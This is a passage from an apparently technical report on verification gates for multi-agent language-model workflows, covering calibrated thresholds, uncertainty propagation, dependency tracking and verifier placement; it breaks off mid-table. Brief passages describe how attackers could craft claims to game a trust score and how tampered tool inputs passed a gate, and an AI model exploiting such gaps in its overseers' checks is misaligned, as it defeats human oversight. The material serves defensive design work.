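The method also works with a bad score, but the gate then holds back more claims. Suppose 12 of the 99 labelled claims were unfaithful, like the notice claim, but scored 0.94 or more. Every threshold up to 0.94 would accept at least those 12 and miss the target, so the gate would have to reject every claim that scored 0.94 or less, including many faithful ones.

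Kotte shows that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and at most a share α of the released ones may be wrong, the gate must withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all outputs, even with a perfect trust score. With 24% wrong and a 10% target, that is 15.6%. A designer can therefore estimate μ and check whether the target is practical before building anything.

### LabourCrew's results

Faria and colleagues compared the calibrated gate with the categorical one. In the categorical gate, a language model labels each claim trusted, partial or untrusted, and the gate accepts those labeled trusted or partial.

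| Result | Categorical | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate (target for the calibrated gate: 10%) | 14.7% | 8.1% |
| Accepted citations that pass the gate's checks | 93.8% | 99.1% |
| Questions with at least one accepted claim | 97.6% | 99.0% |

Slightly more questions got an answer with the calibrated gate, so it doesn't seem to have succeeded just by rejecting more. But the comparison doesn't show that the score separates faithful claims from unfaithful ones better than the model does. The categorical gate had no target to meet, and it accepted claims that the model labeled only partly trustworthy. Accepting only the "trusted" claims might have brought its rate below 10% too. A fairer test would compare the two gates when they accept the same number of claims.

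Faria and colleagues also take the 8.1% as evidence that the guarantee holds in practice, but it is weak evidence. As *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains, this kind of guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. A single gate can exceed its target without contradicting the guarantee, and a single result below the target doesn't confirm it. The measured rate also varies by chance. In a test on 100 claims, a gate with a true rate of 10% would typically land about three percentage points above or below that. Faria and colleagues don't give the number of labelled claims in their account of the calibration.

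### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that the labelled claims and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely, so the new claim must not differ systematically from the labelled ones. Faria and colleagues say they assumed, but did not test, that their labelled claims were representative.

In an agent workflow, replacing a model upstream can easily break this assumption. If LabourCrew's arguing agents moved to a new model that output a confidence of 1.0 where the old one output 0.7, every score would rise by 0.06, and a claim that used to score 0.80 would pass a threshold of 0.85 with no better evidence. A new retrieval agent would similarly change the provenance ratings. New tasks can also break the assumption even if the models stay the same, because questions that combine several sections of the law may more often produce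 exact quotations that don't support the claim. An attacker who learns what raises the score can also write claims that score well.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* gives a limit on the damage:

expected error rate ≤ α + *d*

Here *d* is the largest amount by which the change raises the rate of accepted errors at any fixed threshold. If *d* is 0.05, a gate with a 10% target could have an expected rate of accepted errors of up to 15%. The formula is hard to use in practice because finding *d* requires labelled claims from the new conditions, and anyone who has those can use them to choose a new threshold.

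When Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, they missed the target error rate in 14 of 16 cases. In these cases the model's error rate on the new data was already above the target. Continually adjusting the threshold as correct answers came in didn't help, although it did when conditions changed gradually. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues saw 25–35% more harmful actions in TrustBench when they used the checks for one field, such as healthcare, in another.

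The guarantee can also hold on average while the gate fails on the claims that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a type of item makes up a share *p* of the total, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α / *p* within that type. If cost figures made up 5% of the claims in reports like the Boeing one, every cost figure could be false without breaking an overall limit of 10%. The paper studied the inputs that agents give to their tools, some of which attackers had tampered with. In one test, a gate with a 10% overall limit had an error rate of only 2.9%, yet it let through every tampered field that determined where an action went, such as a payment account.

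Rahman and colleagues solve this by setting a separate threshold for each type, which takes more labels. The smallest target that *n* labelled items can support is 1 / (*n* + 1), so a 10% target needs at least nine items and a 1% target at least 99. With only the minimum number, the gate must reject every unfaithful item among those labelled. Their data had too few passwords and other credentials to support a 1% target, so they grouped these with other high-risk types. They also warn that items from the same run may be correlated, in which case they provide less information than the same number of independent items. For a gate on claims, it would be safer to label one claim from each of 99 runs than 99 claims from a few runs.

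*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends watching for drift and choosing the threshold again when the drift becomes too large, which takes little compute because it involves no training. Getting the new labels may take more work, since in LabourCrew's case a legal reviewer has to read each claim. After replacing a model, a designer would do well to send claims to people until there are enough new labels to set the threshold again.

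## How should doubt about one claim carry over to the claims built on it?

When a conclusion depends on several doubtful premises, a gate can calculate a range for the chance that all of them are true. Narrowing that range requires information about whether the premises are likely to be wrong together. A score alone is of limited use to later steps, because an agent that finds contrary evidence needs a record of the alternatives. When someone withdraws a premise, a program can reliably find the affected claims only if the workflow recorded what each claim depends on.

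### Three premises at 90%

Suppose the analyst agent is preparing to report Boeing's gross profit per aircraft delivered. It needs three figures from earlier steps: revenue, cost and the number of aircraft. Each has a 90% chance of being right.

If the errors are independent, all three figures are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If the gate knows nothing about the dependence between them, it can only say that the probability is between 0.70 and 0.90. The lowest value applies when the errors never coincide, so that the three 10% chances of error add up to 30%. The highest applies when they always coincide. For *n* premises:

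max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

Now suppose all three figures come from one data vendor's page. If the only possible error is that the page shows the wrong year, the figures are all right or all wrong, and the probability is 0.90. If the page shows the wrong year 5% of the time and the rest of the errors are independent, it is about 0.81. A shared source therefore makes it more likely that all the premises are right than the product suggests. (It has the opposite effect when several sources are supposed to confirm the same claim, because three copies of one page are no better than one.)

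A gate could turn this arithmetic into a score for the conclusion in three ways:

| Rule | Score for the conclusion | Three premises at 0.90 | Ten at 0.90 | Ten at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The lowest premise score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Product | All the premise scores multiplied | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Lower bound | 1 minus the premises' total doubt, or 0 if that is negative | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 |

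A workflow that checks each premise against a threshold and adds no penalty for the conclusion in effect uses the minimum rule. That rule is far too generous for ten separate premises at 0.90. The lower bound is never higher than the true probability if the premise scores are accurate, but it would stop almost every conclusion with many moderately doubtful premises. For strong premises, the product and the lower bound give almost the same score, so better evidence for the premises may help more than a better rule.

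A gate can use more than one rule. With a threshold of 0.8, it could forward a conclusion if the lower bound is at least 0.8 and hold it if the minimum is below 0.8. Gross profit per aircraft meets neither condition, so the decision requires more information. The workflow could check whether the figures share a source, or gather better evidence for two of them. Raising two of the scores to 0.99 would raise the lower bound to 0.88.

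These rules need scores that are real probabilities, which many trust scores aren't. They also account only for doubt about the premises. The analyst could still make a mistake in the division, so the gate has to check that step too.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether the whole run will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows this with two steps that both depend on one flip of a fair coin. The agent correctly gives each step a confidence of 0.5. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, which is wrong in both cases.

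Multiplication works if each number is the chance that a step succeeds *given that all the earlier steps succeeded*. Call this *q*ₖ for step *k*, and call the step's ordinary success rate *p*ₖ. The difference between them is:

*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ = *ρ*ₖ × √(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)) × √((1 − *R*ₖ₋₁) / *R*ₖ₋₁)

*R*ₖ₋₁ is the chance that every earlier step succeeded, and *ρ*ₖ is the correlation between that outcome and success at step *k*. Suppose a step succeeds 90% of the time across all runs and the correlation is 0.1. If half of all runs reach this step without errors, it succeeds in 93% of those runs. If only a fifth do, it succeeds in 96% of them. A weak correlation can therefore matter a lot late in a long run, when few runs are still free of errors.

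When step outcomes are positively correlated, multiplying the ordinary success rates underestimates the chance that every step succeeds. Overconfident scores make the product too high. Both problems appeared in the paper's experiments. On short chains of questions, overconfidence dominated, and the product of the agents' confidence scores was too high. Only one of the four conditions showed a correlation between errors, and it was small. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, step outcomes were positively correlated for both models tested, and the product of the success rates was too low for sequences of more than a few steps.

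The formula assumes that a run can't recover from a failed step, but agents can often retry a failed tool call or correct an earlier mistake.

Asking agents how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. Across four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. A designer should therefore compare confidence scores from early and late steps separately with the outcome of the whole run.

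### A step's own doubt and inherited doubt

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) splits the uncertainty at each step into a part that comes from the step itself and a part inherited from earlier steps. Suppose the researcher agent reports a cost of $63.1 billion in half its runs and $71.2 billion in the other half, and the analyst agent always calculates the growth rate correctly. Measuring the analyst's step alone would show no uncertainty, because each cost always gives the same growth rate, but across runs the growth rate is as uncertain as the cost.

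In symbols, with *x* for the task and *y*ₜ for the output of step *t*:

*H*(*y*ₜ | *x*) = *H*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ *I*(*y*ₜ ; *y*ᵢ | *y*ᵢ₊₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

*H* is entropy, which measures how spread out the possible outputs are. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing an earlier output reduces uncertainty about a later one. The first term is the step's own uncertainty, and the sum is the uncertainty it inherits from earlier steps. For the growth rate, the total uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin flip, and all of it is inherited.

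Calculating the sum exactly would mean exploring every path, and there are 100,000 paths when each of five steps has ten possible outputs. UProp instead samples ten outputs at each step and continues from one picked at random, so ten runs of five steps need only 500 outputs. It estimates the inherited part by comparing the output it picked at each earlier step with the alternatives. The more they differ, the more uncertainty the later steps inherit.

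This shortcut is a problem for a gate on claims. In Duan and colleagues' final formula, the later output cancels out, leaving only the variation at the earlier step. The growth rate would therefore inherit uncertainty about which city Boeing is headquartered in, even though it doesn't depend on the city. UProp also measures differences by comparing text, so "$63.1 billion" and "$68.1 billion" count as almost the same.

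Duan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well UProp ranked right answers above wrong ones. On Linux operating system tasks, UProp averaged 0.771 across five models. The best simple alternative, which averaged each step's own uncertainty, got 0.748. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need multi-step reasoning, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593.

Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its score by about five points on the Linux tasks. That drop probably overstates the value of inherited uncertainty, because the simple alternative doesn't use it either and was only 2.3 points behind full UProp.

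Duan and colleagues also report that inherited uncertainty dominates after the first few steps. Some of this results from the formula itself, which adds a term for every earlier step. As printed, the formula makes each term about 7 even when all the sampled alternatives are identical and the term should be zero.

A more basic limit is that UProp measures variation rather than error. If the researcher agent makes the same mistake every time, that mistake adds no uncertainty to later steps.

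### Passing on the alternatives

In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent handing off a claim needs to pass on more than a confidence score. Suppose a researcher agent sends an analyst agent "$71.2 billion, confidence 0.9", and the analyst then finds a press release that casts doubt on the figure. The analyst can't tell from the score that the researcher's second choice was $63.1 billion, or why.

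LProp passes on a list of candidate answers. Each comes with a probability and a set of numbers (usually 64) that the system extracts from the language model's internal state when it considers that answer. These numbers are meant to preserve how the original evidence bears on each candidate. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network calculates an adjustment for each one:

new probability of candidate *i* ∝ old probability × exp(adjustment *i*)

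LProp then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. For some tasks, it first mixes the old probabilities with those the model would give from the new evidence alone.

Shi and colleagues show how this worked on one multiple-choice statistics question, where the correct answer was B:

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Doubt about the leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 0.7% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 91.6% | 8.4% |
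| After a worked solution | 0.5% | 76.9% | 0.9% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| After a check of that solution | 0.7% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

The worked solution multiplied the odds of B against D by about 63. Doubt about the leading answer rose before it fell. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore have forwarded the wrong answer at the handoff, held B after the worked solution, and forwarded B after the check. Shi and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it shows how the method works, but not how well it usually performs.

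They tested LProp on four question sets with two small open models, against UProp and three other methods. LProp had the best answers and the best AUROC in all eight combinations. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Question set | Answer score, best other method | Answer score, LProp | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, LProp | Tokens per question, UProp | Tokens per question, LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
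| BoolQ (yes or no) | 78.7 | 83.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 4,489 | 578 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 67.5 | 72.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 9,473 | 1,931 |
| MMLU maths (multiple choice) | 89.2 | 89.5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 21,313 | 8,977 |
| HotpotQA (open questions) | 51.3 | 52.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 19,002 | 8,260 |

Across all eight combinations, LProp used an average of 71.1% fewer tokens than UProp and 61.2% fewer than AUQ, which has the agent reconsider its answer when its confidence is low.

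The comparison favours LProp in two ways. LProp was trained on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions for each combination, while UProp needs none, and the token counts exclude this training. Shi and colleagues also had the agent reconsider its answer after UProp scored the run, so UProp's score may describe an answer the agent later changed.

A separate test with Qwen3-8B varied what the next agent received. Adding up the four question sets gives these totals for 2,306 questions:

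| Handoff | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First answers, before any new evidence | 1,548 |
| Probabilities of the candidates only | 1,625 |
| Text summary of up to 128 tokens | 1,716 |
| LProp in full | 1,751 |

This supports the argument that numbers alone lose useful information. But a short text summary achieved 83% of LProp's gain. LProp needs access to the model's internal state, which companies that host models usually don't provide, so most designers would probably do better to start with a short note of the alternatives and the evidence for each.

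LProp also can't choose an answer that wasn't among the original candidates. On BoolQ, where "yes" and "no" are always candidates, it corrected 182 of 291 wrong answers. On HotpotQA, which is closer to an ordinary workflow, it corrected 21 of 267. If the researcher's candidates didn't include $63.1 billion, LProp couldn't choose it, whatever evidence came later.

### Checking the premises first

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, propose a stricter rule. A claim passes only if all its premises have passed and the claim follows from them:

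*T*(*c*) = (*T*(*p*) is true for every premise *p* of *c*) and Verify(*c*, premises)

A program first orders the claims so that every premise comes before the claims that use it. For the Boeing report, the verifier would check the two years' costs, then the growth rate and then the explanation. The verifier stops at the first failure, so the wrong cost would end the check before it reached the growth rate.

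Fang and colleagues compared checking a whole calculation at once with checking it one step at a time. They used number triangles, in which each row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row before. A triangle that starts with eight numbers takes 28 additions. When Qwen2.5-72B checked a whole triangle at once, it scored 49.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines accepting correct triangles and finding the first error in wrong ones. It scored 98.1 when it checked one addition at a time.

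That is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence about whether the order of checking matters. Each addition already includes the two numbers to be added, so the verifier could check the additions in any order. The result is better evidence for checking claims one at a time.

Checking steps one at a time can also produce more false alarms. On Olympiad-level maths solutions, it raised the share of wrong solutions in which Llama 3.3 70B found the first error from 30.9% to 57.0%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 90.0% to 64.6%. Long runs are especially likely to be wrongly rejected if they stop at the first failure. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 43% of correct 28-step runs.

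The rule treats a premise that has passed as certain, so the gate still needs the earlier arithmetic to account for any remaining doubt. The rule can also delay good work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) finds that checking everything a claim rests on prevents upstream errors from spreading, at least in its formal model, but can withhold useful updates whose support nobody has confirmed. A gate should at least allow work to continue on branches that don't depend on the failed claim.

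### When someone withdraws an early claim

If a reviewer finds the $71.2 billion error after the report is finished, the workflow has to find every claim that rested on that figure. Truth maintenance systems, an AI technique from the 1970s, store the justification for each belief and retract the belief when its justification fails. *PACMI* (2026) applies this idea to the memory of language-model agents.

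The program has to follow every chain of links to its end. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) proves that this removes the withdrawn premise and all its recorded dependents, and nothing else. A program that followed only one link would remove the growth rate but leave the explanation in the report.

Removing every dependent can go too far, though, because some have other support. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) describes a system that tries to derive such a claim again from its remaining premises before giving it up. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) has a model imagine the premise gone, with everything else unchanged, and judge whether the later claim fails, holds or needs another look. For the Boeing report, with some invented claims added, the results might be:

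| Claim | What it rests on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Costs rose 8.3% | The withdrawn figure and the previous year's cost | Fails, so the analyst recalculates it |
| Supply chain disruptions caused the rise | The growth rate | Fails, because costs didn't rise |
| Costs were above $60 billion | The withdrawn figure and a separate official figure | Holds |
| Boeing's margins were under pressure | The withdrawn figure and a manager's comment | Needs another look |
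| The reviewer's approval | The whole report | Fails, so the reviewer reads the corrected report |
| The city of Boeing's headquarters | The filing's cover page | Doesn't depend on the figure |

The second column is the dependency record, which the workflow has to write as it makes each claim. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that a language model doesn't produce this record by itself and that running the model again can't recover it. A second run might reach the same claim from different evidence. PACMI's tests avoid this difficulty by using links that people had already marked. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) adds that existing repair methods also require a report of which record failed, and an ordinary conversation supplies neither the links nor the report.

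Logging everything an agent reads is an easy substitute for recording what a result depends on, but *MemShift* (2026) warns that the log is only an approximation. If the analyst reads the whole filing but uses only two numbers, the log links the growth rate to every page, which leads to unnecessary checks. If the writer explains the rise from general knowledge, the log shows no source for the explanation, so affected claims can go unchecked. Calculations are easier to trace because fixed code can record their exact inputs.

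If a workflow has no record of which claims depend on which, a model can look for dependents afterwards. The system in *TRACE* (2026) first proposes many possible conflicts between old statements and new evidence, then checks each one. A shared topic isn't enough to make a conflict, so a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel plan, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. Both stages rely on a model's judgement, so they can miss dependents that a record would have caught.

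Reopened claims should go through the gate again. *MemShift* notes that software build systems can safely redo only the affected parts because the same inputs always give the same result. But a writer agent has no such guarantee, and it might change other sentences or introduce a new error while correcting the growth rate. The workflow should also mark the old claims as withdrawn rather than delete them, since somebody may later ask what the original report claimed and why.

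The same record is useful when new evidence weakens a premise without refuting it. If the score for the cost figure in the profit-per-aircraft example falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance that all three premises are true is between 0.4 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate should reopen the conclusion regardless of how the premises' errors are related.

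## Which steps should be checked when checking all of them costs too much?

A designer who can check only a few steps should usually start with the final output and the first step, then move on to steps that combine many inputs. This order comes from a study that planted faults throughout more than 100 workflows, and it assumes that the final check can repair the faults it finds. If it can't, or if the evidence is available only early in the workflow, the first step should take priority. Agreement between agents is a poor reason to skip a check when they all relied on the same source.

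### What checking costs

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured what it costs to check every step of a coding agent. Without checks, the agent solved 75.5% of its tasks. When a verifier chose among three candidate actions at every step, the agent solved 76.2% at 2.16 times the cost. With five candidates, it solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost. Checking with five candidates also shortened the average run from 46.4 steps to 35.9, but the shorter runs saved less than the checks cost.

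A single check can cost far more than the work it checks. Ro and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, found that running one verifier on one output could multiply the time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2.

More expensive checks weren't always better, and some lowered accuracy. One method collects several answers and uses a judge model to settle on the majority answer. On a tool-use test, the model got 65.8% right without this check. Accuracy fell to 39.7% when the judge wrote out the majority answer in its own words, but rose to 71.4% when it only picked the existing answer closest to the majority. Ro and colleagues think accuracy fell because the judge's specialised training made it ignore the required output format.

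### Where a fault does the most damage

Ro and colleagues built a system called Sherlock that decides which steps deserve a verifier. They first ran each workflow normally, then planted a fault at one step, reran everything after it and compared the two final results. They used three kinds of fault, in proportions taken from an earlier study of how multi-agent systems fail:

- a faulty output in place of the real one (52.7%)
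- changed instructions for the step (28.6%)
- missing context from earlier steps (18.7%)

A step's vulnerability is the average change in the final result:

vulnerability(*n*) = average over faults at step *n* of Δ(*y*, *y*′)

Here *y* is the normal result, *y*′ is the result with the fault, and Δ measures the difference in accuracy. Over more than 15,000 runs, final steps were the most vulnerable, followed by initial steps. Among the steps in between, those with more inputs did more damage. Sherlock therefore spends a budget of *k* checks in this order:

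1. the final step
2. the initial step
3. the remaining steps, starting with the one that has the most inputs

Suppose one agent interprets a question, three agents research it, an analyst combines their findings, and a writer produces the answer. If it could check only three of these steps, Sherlock would check the writer, the agent that interprets the question, and the analyst.

The rule uses only the shape of the graph, so Sherlock can apply it to a workflow that a planning model has just created, but it ignores how often each step goes wrong. Suppose the analyst makes a mistake in 20% of runs and 30% of those mistakes spoil the answer, while the writer makes a mistake in 2% of runs and every one spoils the answer. The analyst then spoils 6% of answers and the writer 2%, so if only one step can be checked, it should be the analyst's. The final step's vulnerability is also high partly because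 no later step can repair a fault planted there.

A fixed rule has an advantage over letting the agent choose what to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes earlier measurements of agents with a limited checking budget. These agents mostly checked memories that supported their existing plan. They checked a memory far less often when it stated a relevant constraint than when that constraint had been removed from it.

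Ro and colleagues' placement rule gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced placement with the same budget and the same method of choosing verifiers. This comparison is the cleanest evidence for the rule, although two of the three benchmarks in the test also supplied the fault data the rule is based on.

The full system raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with workflows that had no checks. Llama 3.1 8B did the work, but one of the available verifiers had Llama 3.3 70B criticise its output, so some of the gain probably comes from using a model almost nine times as large rather than from placing the checks well. The other models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A workflow built on a much stronger model would make different mistakes and might gain less from these verifiers.

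### First step or last?

Singh and Pawar advise designers to invest in the first handoff and consider the last gate hard to justify on a tight budget. Sherlock starts at the end. The two studies tested different things:

| | Singh and Pawar | Ro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they planted | Wrong numbers | Faulty outputs, changed instructions and missing context |
| Where they planted it | In the first step's output | At each step in turn |
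| Workflow | Four agents in a line | More than 100 graphs |
| Basis of the checks | Reference values | Criticism, voting or debate by language models |
| Could the final check repair the output? | No | Yes |
| What they measured | Share of planted errors left in the final report | Change in the accuracy of the final answer |

Singh and Pawar's final check could only raise an alarm, which favoured the early gates. In Sherlock, a verifier can return a revised answer, so a final check can help no matter which step caused the problem. Singh and Pawar also count a wrong figure in a report as a surviving error even if nothing depends on it, whereas in Sherlock's tests a fault counts only if it changes the final answer.

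The studies agree more than their advice suggests, because Sherlock also ranks the first step above the middle ones. Whether to check the first or the last step depends on where the evidence is and whether the workflow can still repair the result. Checking a finished program works well because the gate can run it against tests. The end is a bad place to check the Boeing report if the verifier doesn't open the filing, which Sherlock's verifiers aren't required to do.

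If a designer can add only one check to the Boeing workflow, the best choice is probably to compare the cost figure with the filing before the analyst uses it. A second check could go at the end, where a checker who has the filing and can send the report back could also catch mistakes by the analyst and the writer.

### Choosing a verifier and running ahead

Once Sherlock has chosen a step, it has to choose a verifier for it. It gives each one a score:

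utility = accuracy gain − λ × cost

The designer sets λ, the minimum accuracy gain required per unit of cost. Sherlock scores each verifier by subtracting λ times its cost from its accuracy gain. Suppose verifier A gains 10 points at a cost of 8, and verifier B gains 7 points at a cost of 2. With λ at 1, A scores 2 and B scores 5, so Sherlock uses B. With λ at 0.2, A scores 8.4 and B scores 6.6, so it uses A. These gains aren't known in advance, so a small trained model predicts from the step's prompt which verifier will score highest. Verification cost 26.0% less than with AFlow, which finds workflow designs by repeated trial. For a new field, someone must supply example runs with the correct final answers.

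Waiting for a verifier often wastes time because many checks don't change the output. On instruction, coding and maths tasks, the verified output commonly matched the original more than 60–80% of the time. Sherlock therefore lets later steps start while the check runs. If the check changes the output, Sherlock discards the work that depended on the original and restarts from the corrected version (a rollback). In the Boeing workflow, the analyst would start calculating the growth rate while the gate checked the filing. Once the gate found $63.1 billion, Sherlock would discard the 8.3% and rerun the analyst.

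The expected waste is:

(1 − *m*) × cost of the steps run ahead, including their checks

Here *m* is the chance that the verifier leaves the output unchanged. If *m* is 0.8 and those steps cost 5 cents, the expected waste is 1 cent. A designer can cap this expected waste. Sherlock also never runs further ahead than the verifier's running time allows.

A verifier may also reword an answer without changing its meaning, which makes a rollback pointless. Sherlock measures how many words the two versions share, in order, and keeps the later work if the overlap is high enough. This worked fairly well for instruction and tool-use tasks. It failed for code and maths, so Sherlock always rolls back there when the wording changes. In maths, the four measures of text similarity did worse than chance, with AUROC values from 0.23 to 0.35. A gate on figures should also roll back whenever the wording changes,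 because two sentences about Boeing's costs can differ by only one number.

Running ahead reduced the average wait for a fully verified answer by 21.9% to 48.7%, depending on the benchmark, but the saving was only about 5% for the slowest maths runs. The method suits only steps the workflow can undo. It can discard a growth rate, but it can't take back a payment or an email, so those steps should wait for the check.

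### Writing cheap checks in advance

Another way to save money is to make each check cheaper. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VERIMAP, a system that checks every step. A planning model divides the task into subtasks and writes checks for each one before the work starts. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a language model, for example to judge whether a summary covers the main point. If an output fails any check, the agent receives the error message and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan.

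For the Boeing report, the planner could require the researcher agent to return the cost, the year and the exact line of the filing. A program could then confirm that the cost appears in that line. This would catch the misreading even though the planner didn't have the right figure, if the agent copied the line accurately.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o mini for the subtasks. They compared VERIMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with a similar workflow whose verifier received only the subtask's instructions.

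| Test | Single GPT-4.1 agent | General verifier | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about documents) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The planner's checks clearly beat the general verifier on programming and maths. They do less impressively against the single agent, especially on competition maths, where the two differ by 0.4 points.

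Scores on document questions depended heavily on the planner, but VERIMAP scored lower than the general verifier with both planners. On MultiHopRAG, VERIMAP scored 55.8% and the general verifier 65.8% with OpenAI's o3 as the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4, the scores were 64.6% and 79.0%. VERIMAP averaged 7.4 natural-language checks and 0.25 Python checks per task on MultiHopRAG, compared with 14.2 Python checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard. Checks written in advance therefore seem most useful when a program can run them, and less useful for claims like the supply chain explanation.

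False alarms also add up when an output must pass every check, as they do in a long run that stops at the first failed step.

### When is a check worth its price?

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, study this question with a simple mathematical model. Each step makes a new error with probability *g*. If it doesn't, it can still inherit an error from its input, and a check catches an inherited error with probability *ρ*. If *m*ₜ is the share of wrong outputs at step *t*, then:

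*m*ₜ₊₁ = *g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *ρ*)*m*ₜ

Suppose *g* is 5%. Without checks, nearly every output is wrong in a long enough chain. With checks, the share of wrong outputs settles at 9.5% if they catch half of the inherited errors, 6.2% if they catch 80%, and 5% if they catch all of them. Perfect checks add little to ones that catch 80% in this example because neither can repair the errors a step has just made.

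For a single step, a check is worth its price if:

price ≤ *λ*(1 − *g*)*μρ*

Here *λ* is the harm done by a wrong output and *μ* is the chance that the input is wrong. If the harm is 100, *g* is 5% and the check catches 80% of inherited errors, a check that costs 1 is worth running once the input has at least a 1.3% chance of being wrong.

The paper's threshold result concerns a choice between two checks. One is cheap but relies on tools that sometimes break without anyone noticing, such as a test runner. The other is more expensive and always works equally well, such as an independent reviewer. The gate sees a noisy warning signal and uses it to estimate *b*, the chance that the tools are broken. Suppose the cheap check catches 80% of inherited errors when the tools work and 20% when they don't, while the reviewer catches 90% and costs 4 more. With a harm of 100, a 20% chance of a wrong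 input and *g* at 5%, the reviewer's extra benefit is:

100 × 0.95 × 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.8 + 0.6*b*) = 1.9 + 11.4*b*

This exceeds the extra cost of 4 when *b* is above about 18%, so the gate should use the reviewer above that threshold and the cheap check below it.

Such a single switching point exists only if broken tools damage the cheap check enough compared with how many new errors they cause. Otherwise, the reviewer's advantage can shrink as *b* rises, because neither check can repair new errors. Anand and Singh's condition for an advantage that never shrinks is:

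(1 − *δ*)*ρ*_F(1 − *g*_D) ≥ (*g*_D − *g*_N)(*ρ*_R − *δρ*_F)

Normally, the cheap check catches a fraction *ρ*_F of inherited errors and the robust check catches a fraction *ρ*_R. When the tools break, the cheap check's catch rate falls to *δ* times its normal value. New errors occur at rate *g*_D when the tools are broken and *g*_N when they work. In the example, the condition holds unless broken tools raise the rate of new errors from 5% to more than about 49%.

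With four options (no check, the reviewer, the test runner and repeated sampling), the gate again uses the test runner while *b* is low and then switches once to another option, provided the rate of new errors stays the same. That option may be no check if the remaining checks cost more than they save.

The model makes the strong assumption that a check affects neither later errors nor later warning signals, so the best choice at each step depends only on that step. In a real workflow, catching the wrong cost figure also protects the growth rate and the explanation that depend on it, so the rule undervalues early checks. The designer of a propagation-aware gate could partly correct for this by raising *λ* for claims with many important dependents.

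The model also treats every output as entirely right or entirely wrong and assumes that, given the state of the tools, missed errors are independent of new ones. Anand and Singh tested their results on simulations of the same model. Their only trial with language models used four small tasks and no broken tools, so it doesn't test the rule.

### When a wide majority is misleading

If several agents vote on a claim, a gate might save money by checking only the close votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) uses a calculation with nine voters to show when this goes wrong. Each voter is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, the voters share flawed evidence, such as a data vendor's page with the wrong figure, and most of them get the answer wrong. A verifier that is wrong 2%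 of the time can replace the majority's answer.

These are the chances that the majority is wrong, calculated from the model:

| Vote | Flawed evidence misleads 80% of voters | Flawed evidence misleads 90% of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the first case, close votes are the best ones to check. In the second, a unanimous vote is more likely to be wrong than a 5–4 vote. Nine voters all choose the right answer 13.4% of the time when their evidence is good (0.8⁹), and all choose the wrong answer 38.7% of the time when it is flawed (0.9⁹). Although flawed evidence is rare, it therefore accounts for nearly a quarter of unanimous votes.

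Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared three ways of spending about the same number of checks. "Close votes" here means 5–4 and 6–3.

| Final answers that are wrong | 80% misled | 90% misled |
|---|---|---|
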